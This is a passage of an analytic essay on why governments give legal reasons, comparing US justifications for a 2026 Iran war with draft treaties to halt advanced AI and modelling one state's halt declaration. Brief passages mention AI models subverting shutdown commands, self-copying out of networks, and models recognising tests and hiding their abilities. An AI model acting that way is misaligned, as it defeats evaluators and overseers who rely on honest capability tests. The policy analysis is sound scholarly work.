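Finucane argued in March that a new letter to the Council was a sign of a new use of force. Rubinstein answered that the letter had "no legal significance" on this point, since the United States often sends such letters in the middle of a conflict. That is a reasonable account of American practice, but it also means that the government treats its newest letter as a formality when a critic cites it, while still relying on older letters that help its case.

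### Defending Israel from an attack that nobody identified

The United States also claimed to be defending Israel. That claim requires Israel to have had a right to defend itself, which in turn requires an armed attack by Iran. Neither letter named a particular attack as the trigger for the American operation. Rubinstein's memorandum cited the Hamas attack of October 2023 and Iran's missile and drone barrages of April and October 2024. Finucane replied that the memorandum didn't explain how the Hamas attack counted as Iran's, and that both barrages had followed Israeli attacks on Iranian or allied targets. The International Court held in *Nicaragua* in 1986 that arming a militia is not in itself an armed attack.

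In *Nicaragua* the Court also required the country under attack to ask for help. The two letters mention close coordination with Israel but no request from it. Rubinstein, however, wrote that the United States was acting "at the request of" Israel. Having to write at length made the legal case tidier, as it did in the solar panel dispute.

The views of two Israeli scholars, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, better show how earlier events and statements can undermine a later reason. They had considered the imminence of the nuclear threat important in judging Israel's 2025 campaign. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, reports that they found the 2026 campaign harder to justify. A ceasefire had separated the two campaigns, and by all accounts the 2025 bombing had set back Iran's nuclear programme. Trump had gone further and said that it had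 "obliterated" the nuclear sites. Such claims of success make it harder for a government to explain why it needs another operation so soon.

Imminence was the easiest claim for outsiders to check, and it held up worst. In the March letter the government wrote that any analysis of imminence must consider Iran's conduct since the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. Within a week the director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation". The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran could begin to develop intercontinental missiles before 2035 if it chose to. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had said shortly before the war that Iran was not enriching uranium. On 2 March he gave another reason, that Israel was about to attack anyway and Iran would then have hit American forces. Lawmakers were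 furious at the idea that Israel had chosen the timing, and Rubio retracted the explanation.

By April, Rubinstein was writing that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". Corn and Kittrie had explained that a government may be unable to prove an attack is imminent without releasing secret intelligence, whereas the claim of an ongoing conflict rests largely on events that are already public. In the terms of the sceptics' model, the government moved from a reason that was likely to be discredited to one that was less likely to be. The war did not change as a result. A ceasefire had begun on 7 April, but for other reasons.

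In a footnote to the memorandum, Rubinstein went further than either letter, arguing that the last real chance to stop a nuclear attack by a hostile state may come before that state has a nuclear weapon. In 1981 the United States had held that dangerous capacity alone didn't justify a strike, and no one announced that this position had changed.

### What the president told Congress

Trump had said he didn't need international law, and D'Alessandra thinks he and many of his officials regard it as irrelevant to what the United States does. His administration still wrote to the Security Council. A two-page letter proves little, since officials have been sending them for decades and can do it almost by habit. The memorandum took real work, and its timing suggests it was meant for Congress. The State Department put it on its website without sending it to the press, according to a Reuters report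 carried by The Algemeiner, *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran's 'Aggression' Over Decades*. Congressional aides thought the administration was trying to get ahead of 1 May, when the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit on an unauthorized war would run out.

On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that "the hostilities that began on February 28, 2026, have terminated", because there had been no exchange of fire since the ceasefire. Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) noted that this effectively reset the clock. Ten days earlier his Legal Adviser had written that the armed conflict "continues to this day".

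The two statements can just about be reconciled, because "hostilities" under an American statute might stop while an "armed conflict" under international law continues through a ceasefire. But the navy was still blockading Iran, and a blockade is an act of war. A letter to Trump on the website of Senator Kaine's office called the statement false. Finucane had already pointed to a more awkward problem. If a single conflict had been going on since June 2025, as Rubinstein said, the sixty days had run out long before the new campaign started.

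The administration told foreign governments that it was fighting one long war, because a war already under way supposedly needed no new justification, but it told Congress that the war was short, because a short war needed no vote. Each description suited the law its audience cared about, and both were online for anyone to compare.

The letter of 1 May did rule out one argument. Lawfare pointed out that earlier administrations had sometimes claimed that a report to Congress was not the kind that starts the sixty-day clock. Trump seemed to give up that claim by acknowledging that hostilities "began on February 28". This is the clearest case in the episode of a stated reason narrowing a government's later options, but the government needed only a different argument to avoid that limit.

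In June Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran, and both houses of Congress passed resolutions against further hostilities without their approval. On 7 July he ordered new strikes, accusing Iran of breaking the agreement by attacking merchant ships (Al-Monitor, *Trump sends Congress formal notice Iran conflict has resumed*, 2026). *Trump notifies Congress of new war against Iran* (O'Brien, Shane and Satter, 2026) reported that his notice to Congress, dated 10 July, gave the administration another sixty days. Declaring the first round over in May had allowed the count to restart. The Daily Wire observed that the June resolutions had limited legal force and that Trump would almost certainly veto anything stronger. The strikes continued, and at the end of August Iran complained to the Security Council about another one, on Larak Island (Press TV, *Iran slams US attack on Larak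 as war crime*, 2026).

Elster's consistency constraint depends on an audience that hears both statements and can penalize the speaker for the difference between them. Members of Congress heard both, and enough of them objected to pass a resolution, but probably not the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### What the allies did

Some allies did limit their support for the United States. Finucane reports that Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation with it to avoid complicity in a war they thought illegal. European leaders also refused Trump's request for military help in reopening the Strait of Hormuz.

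Spain would have had the same objection if the United States had never sent its letter of 10 March. Waltz had already defended the war in the Council on the day it began, and the letter added nothing that would have surprised a Spanish lawyer. A better letter might have helped, but only with better facts, such as a recent Iranian attack that Spain could verify. The war and the lack of a good reason for it caused the loss, and stating a bad reason added little or nothing.

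Even so, the episode is evidence about L, the loss a government suffers when others reject its reasons. As D'Alessandra explains, international law forbids other states to assist an act of aggression. A government that lends an air base to an ally must therefore consider its own legal position, and its lawyers will ask about the war's legal basis whatever its voters think. Egan had made a similar point from the American side, saying that partners want to understand the legal basis before they cooperate. An ally's need for legal cover is probably a more reliable source of pressure than public anger about a weak argument, because it arises each time the first government asks an ally for help.

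The pressure was modest. Britain relaxed its limits, and by late March D'Alessandra described Britain as defending its own bases and nationals against Iranian retaliation. There is no sign that either country's restrictions shortened the campaign or removed a target from it. The Europeans who stayed out of the strait also had ordinary reasons to avoid a dangerous mission in a war they hadn't chosen.

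The war was unpopular in the United States, but the polls that Reuters cited in April were about the price of petrol, for which a clear majority of Americans blamed Trump. Voters who might have forgiven a bad legal argument still had to buy petrol, and nothing suggests that a better argument would have made them happier about the price.

### Reasons that governments kept to themselves

The Iran letters are evidence that the reasons a powerful government gave in the past may do little to restrain it. But the attacks on Yugoslavia in 1999 and on Syria in 2017 and 2018 are evidence that officials in the same government have worried about what they put on record.

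In October 1998, before NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo, Britain circulated a note to its allies arguing that NATO could lawfully intervene without the Security Council "on grounds of overwhelming humanitarian necessity". The United States wanted to intervene but didn't want to adopt this legal theory. NATO instead cited a combination of circumstances that it called unique to Kosovo. Matheson, the acting Legal Adviser, admitted that this justification didn't satisfy every scholar, but thought it served the allies' purposes "without courting unnecessary trouble for the future".

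The United States kept to this approach over Syria. In 2017 and again in 2018 it cited its national interest in deterring chemical weapons, but did not adopt Britain's humanitarian theory. In 2018 James Mattis, the defence secretary, said only that the allies had done "what we believe was right under international law".

This caution would make little sense if legal reasons had no consequences and bound nobody. The American government could have endorsed the argument a close ally had already written, which would have pleased that ally and given critics at home an answer. Instead it put up with complaints from scholars, questions from a senator and a lawsuit demanding its legal analysis of the 2017 strike. Its lawyers must have expected that announcing a doctrine would cause problems for the government later.

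A sceptic can accept all this and still question what the lawyers feared. Matheson said the allies didn't want to weaken the limits on force. They were worried about what Russia or someone else might do with a right of humanitarian intervention, and there is no sign that they expected the doctrine to hold back the United States. On this reading, the silence supports the argument that strained reasons loosen a rule, but not the argument that reasons restrain the government giving them. The attacks went ahead in all three cases. NATO also had nineteen members in 1999, and a vague formula is often what that many governments can agree on.

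I think the sceptic is mostly right about this. Stating a legal reason can set a precedent that weakens a rule the government values, but the easiest way to avoid that is to act and say less. Article 51 allows this, since a government that doesn't claim self-defence doesn't have to write to the Council. The duty therefore applies only to governments that have a legal reason of the required kind. A treaty could close this gap by attaching the duty to the act, whatever the government's reason.

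Withholding a legal argument also achieved less than the lawyers hoped. Putin cited Kosovo to defend the annexation of Crimea, although NATO had avoided announcing a doctrine, because other governments can cite an act as easily as an argument. Keitner notes that China said nothing about international law after the 2017 strike but condemned the 2018 strikes as violations of it. China's president was Trump's guest in Florida on the night of the 2017 strike, which is a simpler explanation for the difference than the lack of a legal claim, such as Britain's 2018 paper, for China to reject.

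A government could more candidly admit that its use of force was illegal and defend it on moral grounds, which would leave the rule as it was. An independent commission on Kosovo concluded in 2000 that the bombing had been illegal but justified, and an essay in Just Security considers whether states might turn to the idea of "illegal but legitimate" force after the Iran war. Neither the United States nor Britain has been willing to make such an admission.

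The United States' reticence over Kosovo and Syria may have limited the legal grounds it could later give for war with Iran. In January 2026, when Iran's government was killing thousands of protesters, Trump promised them that help was on its way, and after the bombing began he urged Iranians to take over their government. Neither the March letter nor the April memorandum gives rescuing civilians or overthrowing the government as a legal ground. The second omission is unsurprising, because overthrowing a government is not a lawful aim of war. Rescuing civilians might have been arguable if the United States, like Britain, had spent the previous 27 years building a doctrine of humanitarian intervention. It had avoided doing so, and its lawyers argued self-defence instead.

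## What draft agreements to halt AI would make a state explain

No international agreement to halt AI development is in force, so no government has yet had to explain a halt under one. In 2026 Finke described efforts to reach such an agreement as "still in very early stages". But researchers have written drafts, and a gap in a draft is much easier to fix than a gap in a treaty that governments have relied on since 1945.

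Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Halt" for a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI that lasts until researchers have good grounds to think development can resume without catastrophe. They call the technical, legal and institutional means of imposing a Halt an "Off Switch". Somebody would have to decide when to use it. A halt determination is a state's finding that AI development must stop, either because someone has broken a prohibition or because AI has reached a capability trigger, the level of ability at which an agreement requires developers to stop. A state could make this finding about its own companies, but other governments will want reasons most when the finding is about their companies.

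### A limit on computing power

The fullest draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The draft's fifteen articles would put the United States and China in charge at first and ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

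Nobody could safely test a system for that ability. The drafters would have preferred limits based on what a system can do, but they say no one can confidently predict this before training, so they limit computation instead. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A run above 10^22 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each country must also register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, and someone using them would need about two years to reach the banned level.

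A numerical limit makes a state's reasons easier to check. Inspectors with access to a data centre can confirm or refute the claim that a training run exceeded 10^24 operations. In Morse and Pratt's experiments, a UN body could undo the effect of a false factual claim but not of an excuse. The draft also directs the parties to assume that any unauthorized training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a state that discovers such a run doesn't have to prove what its owners intended.

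But breaking the limit doesn't show that a system is dangerous. The drafters cite an estimate that each year developers need only about a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of ability. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit unless they could stop that progress, which the draft tries to do by restricting research.

An AI's abilities do matter at one point in the draft. The draft creates a Coalition Technical Body, which monitors permitted training runs and can order a pause if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This resembles a capability trigger, although the draft sets no level. The draft doesn't require the body to give reasons for a pause, and the American and Chinese inspectors don't have to give any when they refuse to approve a run. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits immediately for up to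 thirty days, also without publishing an explanation.

But when the governing body, the Executive Council, proposes an amendment, it must send every party "an explanation of the rationale and expected effects". The draft requires reasons for the slowest kind of decision but not for the fastest ones, where a mistake would be hardest to catch in time.

### The Protective Action Statement

Article XII lets a single party act against dangerous AI work on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The party may sabotage the work with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre, whether the target is in another member state or in a country that never joined. These Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or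 an appeal to the UN Security Council. It doesn't need anyone's permission, so its finding is self-judging when it acts.

The state must accompany each Protective Action with a public Protective Action Statement that does four things:

- explains the protective purpose of the action;
- identifies the AI activities and assets it targets;
- states the conditions on which the action will stop;
- commits the state to stopping once those conditions are met.

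This is more than Article 51 of the UN Charter requires. A government that names one data centre in its Statement and then bombs a dozen has contradicted that Statement. Critics can also hold the government to the specific stopping condition it published.

The list omits the evidence and the legal basis. A state must have credible evidence, but it doesn't have to publish or even describe that evidence. A government could satisfy all four requirements by writing that it acted to prevent superintelligence, that it disabled a named computing cluster engaged in prohibited work, and that it will stop once inspectors confirm the cluster is out of use. Readers still couldn't tell how the government knew what the cluster was doing.

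The state also doesn't have to say which rule the target broke. Article XII covers breaches of six articles, from developing superintelligence to failing to register chips. Which rule was broken matters because the assumption about intent applies only to training beyond the limits. A state that attacks an unregistered cluster still needs evidence that the owners were aiming at superintelligence, but it doesn't have to include any in the Statement. It doesn't have to explain why a milder measure would have failed, either. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says Article XII obliges states "to clearly and publicly state their reasoning", but the text requires less than that.

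Scher and colleagues offer their draft as an illustration and leave many details to later annexes, so negotiators could add these items. The legal basis would be easy to add, but evidence would be harder because much of it would come from spies and intercepted messages. The technical body has a division for receiving secret intelligence, and a treaty could require the acting state to deposit its evidence there. But under Article X the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If the United States acted on a report from an informant in Beijing, depositing that report would reveal it to the Chinese government. A deposit rule would therefore work only if the evidence went to someone other than the two rivals.

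A state that used armed force would probably have to give its legal basis elsewhere, in an Article 51 letter to the Security Council. Article XII cites the right of self-defence under Article 51 and adds that the speed of the threat "may require pre-emptive actions". Many governments would dispute that claim, since training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The drafters list the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 among their precedents, but the legal case for those strikes was weak.

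The draft requires no Statement for sanctions, because it treats them as a step before Protective Actions. A government could announce that a rival's AI work must stop, and could cut off the rival's supply of chips, without having to explain either step under Article XII.

### "As soon as security permits"

The Statement is due when the action begins "or as soon as security permits". A state has good reason not to publish a list of targets before its aircraft reach them. But the draft sets no final deadline and doesn't specify who judges when security permits, so in practice the acting state decides. By comparison, the International Health Regulations give a government 48 hours to explain its border restrictions.

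Covert sabotage is the difficult case. The drafters also cite as a precedent Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it together. Neither government would have thought that security permitted a Statement then, and a state that carried out a similar operation against a data centre might never issue one.

The draft gives states a reason to publish. The parties promise not to treat Protective Actions "meeting the above requirements" as aggression or as a justification for using force. Read literally, the promise does not protect a state that attacks and never issues a Statement. In the model from the sceptics' case, this rule increases what a state loses by staying silent, which Article 51 does much less directly. The open-ended deadline weakens this incentive, because a silent government can always claim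 that its Statement is still coming.

### Who may ask, and who may judge

Article XI lets any party question another's conduct, including its use of Protective Actions. The questioned party must acknowledge the query within 36 hours and provide "clarification" within five days. This could reveal more than the Statement does, since the questioner can ask directly about the evidence. It also gives a suspected state a chance to explain itself before anyone attacks it, for instance by showing that an unregistered cluster is used for weather forecasting.

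The drafters modeled their agreement on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for such answers. They cut this to five, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before acting. But the Council has no deadline to rule, and a state with an urgent concern doesn't have to ask any questions first. A country outside the agreement has no right to ask questions, even if it is the one under attack.

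The Executive Council must review every Protective Action. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the state responsible, require that state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it. These penalties are severe compared with those for the duties discussed so far. But a Statement can meet all its requirements without addressing necessity or proportionality, so the Council would need to ask for more information.

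The Council's voting rule is a bigger problem. Its initial members are the United States and China, and Article III requires consensus for all its "proactive" decisions. No rule makes a member stand aside when the Council judges that member's conduct. Neither country could stop a review from opening, since Article XII requires one, but either could refuse to agree to a finding against itself. The draft doesn't define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that judging a past act doesn't count. But MIRI says the Council governs "by unanimous consensus", which suggests that it intended no such exception.

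The same rule affects which facts the reviewer can get. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites need the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions. A Protective Action must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, but a Council member carrying out the action could delay the certification.

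The obvious remedy is to take away the acting state's vote, which would work in a larger Council, as the draft permits. In a Council of two, the other member would be the sole judge, so China alone would decide whether an American raid on a Chinese data centre had been necessary. While the Council has only two members, its review could restrain France or India if Washington and Beijing agreed, but could do little to restrain the United States and China, the two countries best able to attack a data centre.

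### Leaving the agreement

Like the NPT, Article XV lets a party withdraw over "extraordinary events", but it drops the NPT's requirement to state what those events are. The withdrawing state only has to notify the technical body twelve months ahead. Scher and colleagues don't explain the omission. They quote the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for the clause, but that convention does require such a statement.

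The draft agreements rely on physical barriers instead. During the twelve months, the state must, under supervision, destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or remove them from its territory. It remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. If a government complied with all this, its reasons for leaving would hardly matter.

However, a government determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips first, and a year is long enough for the other parties to act on an explanation. If a country were leaving because it suspected a rival of hiding a data centre, the others could try to have the site inspected. If it simply wanted the economic benefits of better AI, they would need a different response. The parties could learn the country's reason if the treaty had one more sentence requiring it to explain.

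A duty to name the events wouldn't guarantee a useful answer. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited Soviet and American missile defences, included such a duty too. President George W. Bush's public explanation for the American withdrawal in 2002 was that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from future missile attacks. He also cited the changes in world politics since the Soviet Union collapsed. The collapse was undeniable, but whether it now endangered American interests was a matter of judgement.

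Finke, who studied how agreements to limit AI might end, recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. He would also allow withdrawal after extraordinary events with only four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken. He worries that a country outside the agreement could suddenly catch up.

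Finke assumes that the parties can't switch off one another's chips. The great powers would then face only minor material consequences for breaking the agreement, and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. He adds that a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI continue to gain from trading with countries without it, but he is uncertain whether they will.

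If so much depends on reputation, other governments must be able to tell a justified withdrawal from a pretext. Finke rates extraordinary-events clauses low on verifiability, but his recommendation doesn't specify whether a state leaving an AI agreement would have to disclose anything. If he is right about reputation, disclosure would be among the most valuable things to require.

### Proposals based on what AI can do

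Other proposals give more weight to a system's abilities. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that uses computing power only to select systems for close examination. Government AI safety institutes would then test those systems during development. If the institutes judged that a system posed an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse or loss of human control, the states would have to ensure that its development paused.

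Under this treaty the developer does most of the explaining. It has to convince the institutes, which may demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are below a set level. The recommendations don't require an institute to publish its reasons for a pause, or a state to justify enforcing one. The lack of reasons would matter most across borders, because Scholefield and colleagues expect some tests to need such deep access that an institute could run them only on systems from its own country. The institutes would then have to accept one another's results, and a Chinese institute told only that an American one had found a system "acceptable" would have little basis for judging that result.

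In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems partly as those that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". MeriTalk reports that the ban would extend to dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The bill is domestic, so it would give no foreign government a right to an explanation. Sanders's office states in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements.

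Finke also considers an international limit based on what a system can do, such as copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks of a certain severity. This would track the danger more closely than a limit on computation. He thinks it would be hard to define levels of ability that a determined developer couldn't get around, and prefers limits that are easier to verify.

A state invoking a capability trigger would have to rely on tests, and testing is an immature science. Rewording a question can change a system's score considerably. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that although a system that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, one that passes may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon, which takes much more than answering questions about biology. He suggests starting from the evidence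 that would persuade policymakers and the public to accept a pause, and designing tests to produce it, such as a controlled trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with the system's help. If the parties agreed on such tests in advance, a state calling for a halt could publish a result that other governments had already agreed would be a good reason for one.

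## What each view predicts when one state declares an AI halt

A hypothetical treaty has one capability trigger, which is a model's ability to copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control without human help. The parties never agreed on how to test for this ability, so each may decide for itself whether a model has it and, if so, demand a halt. That party must publish its reasons, but no court or council has the right to judge them.

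State A announces that a model belonging to a company in State B has reached the trigger for a halt. It demands that B stop all further work on the model, and asks the countries that make AI chips not to sell any to B until B complies. A's own AI companies compete with B's.

### Before, during and after the announcement

People who think public reasons restrain governments expect the duty to affect A before anyone outside hears of a halt. Officials who know they will have to publish reasons ask their technical staff what the evidence proves. If it proves only that B's model once wrote part of a program for copying itself, A drops the demand or asks for an inspection instead. If A goes ahead, it names the model, describes what the model did and says what would end the halt. Months later it lifts the embargo because B has met that condition. A also finds it hard to object when someone applies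 the same reading of the trigger to one of A's own models.

A sceptic who thinks that giving reasons doesn't restrain states expects A's ministers to decide first, perhaps because B's company is about to overtake A's. Their staff would then look for a part of the treaty that fits. The published statement would cite "credible intelligence" and give few details. If B invited inspectors and they found nothing, A would reply that the company had hidden the model. If A's own model later did the same thing, A would claim an exception, for instance because its model runs in a secure building.

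Ian Hurd's view of law as permission suggests that the treaty would make a large difference, but for the worse. Without the treaty, A's trade minister might have called the embargo economic warfare and refused to support it, but the treaty lets A describe the embargo as enforcing an agreement. B can then use the same argument to demand a halt in A.

A vague statement on the day of the announcement fits all of these accounts, since even an honest government might leave out details to protect a spy. Records of what A's officials considered beforehand would be better evidence, as would what A does once B has met the condition for ending the halt.

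### A halt without published reasons

In June 2026 the United States stopped public access to two AI models without publishing any reasons. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the American company Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply (HSF Kramer, *License to Model*, 2026). It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, suggested this might be the "pause" that safety experts had been calling for, though the letter restricted access to the models and not work on new ones.

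No treaty required the government to explain its decision, and it gave little explanation. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials had given only spoken evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in making the evidence sound weak, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) also noted that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, so some people speculated that officials were targeting the company.

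The government seems to have suffered little from its silence beyond that speculation. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, did sue. On 26 June the government let a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

A government can evidently stop a model within hours while giving almost no explanation, at least if the company is in its own territory. State A has no such power over State B's company, so it has to persuade other countries to help.

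### Which facts tip the result

In the sceptics' model, a government acts if its gain, V, exceeds its expected loss, p × L, where p is the chance that others discredit its reasons and L is the loss if they do. A raid on a militia's depot brings the gain whether or not anyone believes the reasons. But a chip embargo to enforce state A's AI halt works only if the supplier countries join it. If they reject A's reasons, A suffers the loss and gets no halt, so it comes out ahead only if (1 − p) × V exceeds p × L.

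Suppose A gains 30 from stopping a model that has reached the trigger, and 7 from slowing down a rival, whether or not the model is dangerous. If A's intelligence agencies think it 90% likely that the model has reached the trigger, V is 0.9 × 30 + 7 = 34. If they think it 10% likely, V is 0.1 × 30 + 7 = 10. Let L be 40. The table gives A's expected gain from declaring a halt.

| What other states can do | A has strong evidence (V = 34) | A has weak evidence (V = 10) |
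|---|---|---|
| They can't check, but they trust A (p = 0.1 in both cases) | +27: declares | +5: declares |
| They can't check, and they distrust A (p = 0.5 in both cases) | −3: keeps quiet | −15: keeps quiet |
| They can run a reliable test (p = 0.1 if the evidence is strong, 0.7 if weak) | +27: declares | −25: keeps quiet |

The sceptics are right about the top row. A declares a halt whether or not the model is probably dangerous, so other states learn nothing from its announcement. In the middle row, other states distrust A, so they disregard a false alarm but also a true one about a model that is probably dangerous. Supporters of the duty get the result they hope for only when there is a reliable test.

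A goes ahead on weak evidence if p is below 0.2, and on strong evidence if p is below about 0.46. If A made all the chips itself and could enforce the halt alone, these limits would rise to 0.25 and 0.85. Depending on suppliers therefore makes A only slightly less likely to raise a false alarm, but much more likely to keep quiet about a real danger when others distrust it. Harsher penalties have a similar drawback. Raising L to 90 would lower the limits to 0.1 and about 0.27, so honest governments would also need to be surer that others would believe them.

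### Why a false alarm is hard to expose

Sales records and satellite images can reveal the chips and electricity used in a large training run, but not what the model can do. Only the company and the people it admits can test a model that isn't on sale. B therefore can't easily refute A's claim without giving outsiders access to its most valuable technology, and it looks guilty if it refuses.

People who have seen the same evidence can disagree about what it means. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique that it believed had alarmed the government in June. It accepted that the technique had made Fable find software flaws, but said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same ability. The dispute was mostly about whether the ability was dangerous enough to justify a recall. A and B could disagree in the same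 way if B's model had copied itself in a laboratory where engineers had left passwords accessible. A would say that the model had done it without help, while B would say that the accessible passwords had made it easy.

Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and may then hide what they can do. Suppose A's allies think there is a 50% chance that B's model can copy itself. If a model with this ability reveals it in 90% of tests, a test that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If the model reveals it in only 40% of tests, the chance falls only to about 38%. Luca Righetti's point that failing a test of dangerous knowledge is reassuring holds only if the model tried to pass. A positive result is still convincing, because a model is unlikely to copy itself across a network by accident. But B can no longer use a negative result to show that it is innocent, so a false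 accusation is harder to discredit.

Finke expects companies to work hard at meeting whatever conditions an agreement sets, whether or not that makes their systems safe. He also warns that someone might spend resources to keep a halt in force after the danger has passed. A vague trigger makes both easier, since it helps A make a false accusation and B deny a true one.

### Evidence that A can't publish

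A may know about B's model from an informant inside the company. If A publishes what the informant said, B may identify the informant. Deeks concluded in *Secret Reason-Giving* that reasons a government gives only in secret can serve some of the purposes of public ones, though less well.

Officials still have to give reasons that persuade their superiors, the subordinates who will carry out the decision, and colleagues in other agencies. Deeks thinks colleagues are often the hardest to satisfy, because they know the facts and may belong to a rival department. Officials also consider people who might read the file later. A former CIA lawyer described asking how the American public would see a covert operation if it leaked, which he called "the *Washington Post* test". This suggests that A should have its trade and foreign ministries examine the intelligence agency's case before ministers announce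 anything.

Foreign governments can hear secret reasons too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States gave its NATO allies a classified briefing on al-Qaeda's responsibility, to persuade them to invoke the alliance's promise of collective defence. The allies couldn't overrule an American decision, but they could withhold their help, and A's chip suppliers could do the same. A would have a harder case to make. The 2001 briefing only had to show who was behind attacks that everyone had seen, while A would have to show that the model had done anything at all.

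A could copy the format used for the UN Security Council's sanctions lists. Since 2006 a government that wants to add a person to the list of al-Qaeda and Taliban suspects has had to submit a "statement of the case" and mark which parts the sanctions committee may release. A could give its whole case to the supplier countries and a shorter version to everyone, including B.

A summary of reasons may not satisfy a judge. The European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after a UN Security Council committee listed him in October 2001. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze because the EU had never told him the evidence against him. The European Commission then sent him a summary of the reasons and kept the freeze. The court ruled against the EU again in 2013 because it had produced no evidence to support the allegations. European officials had accepted the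 UN committee's conclusion without obtaining the evidence for it.

If a country stopped selling chips to B on A's word and one of its chipmakers sued, a judge there too might ask what the ban was based on, and the government would have only A's briefing to show. A government that expects such a lawsuit has a practical reason to demand better evidence from A before imposing a ban. Courts in the supplier countries could thus end up reviewing A's reasons, although the treaty gives them no such role.

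Deeks acknowledges that secret reasons have weaknesses. Officials may treat giving them as a formality, all think alike, or feel unable to object. American officials relied for several years on secret legal memoranda approving harsh interrogation methods. An administration may also give a credible reason that isn't its real one, as a sceptic would suspect of A. But secret reasons can also bind a government later, because colleagues who heard them expect similar cases to end the same way. If A's analysts have written that copying in a laboratory counts, they will remember it when a model built in A does the same, and some might leak the file.

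### Why A needs other states to believe it

Few companies make advanced AI chips or the machines needed to produce them, and many are in places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Scher and colleagues count on this concentration to track new chips. It also gives the supplier countries a large say in whether A's halt happens. The United States could bomb Iran without Spanish air bases, but A can't cut off B's chips if the countries that make them keep selling. Those countries would lose sales by stopping, so they have more reason than most allies to examine A's case carefully. If they catch A exaggerating, they may not believe A the next time, when the danger could be real.

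The halt will arouse suspicion from the start because it suits A so well. Jon Elster thought listeners would distrust a principle that perfectly matched the speaker's interests, and a rule that stops only one's competitor comes close to that. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Either country would seem to benefit from demanding that the other halt, because the leader would protect its lead and the pursuer would gain time to catch up.

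A can reduce this suspicion by stopping its own comparable work too. It would then give up the 7 it gained from slowing its rival and lose another 10 from the pause in its own work. With strong evidence, it would still gain 17 (27 − 10) if everyone believed it. With weak evidence, it would lose 7 even if everyone believed it, so it would have no reason to raise a false alarm. Other states could then learn something from A's announcement even if they couldn't test B's model. They would need to check that A had stopped, but chips and electricity are easier to monitor than a model's abilities.

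### Holding A to its own score

In another version of the case, the treaty names a test. Testers give a model 20 chances to copy itself out of a sealed network, and the trigger for a halt is 10 successes. A announces that B's model succeeded 12 times. The next spring, a model from one of A's companies succeeds 14 times.

A could halt its own model. It could claim that the test is unreliable, but then it would have no reason to keep punishing B. It could claim an exception because its company has better security, but B could make the same claim. The American government could tell foreign governments that its conflict with Iran was one long war and tell Congress that it was a short one, but A has no similar way to describe 14 as less than 12.

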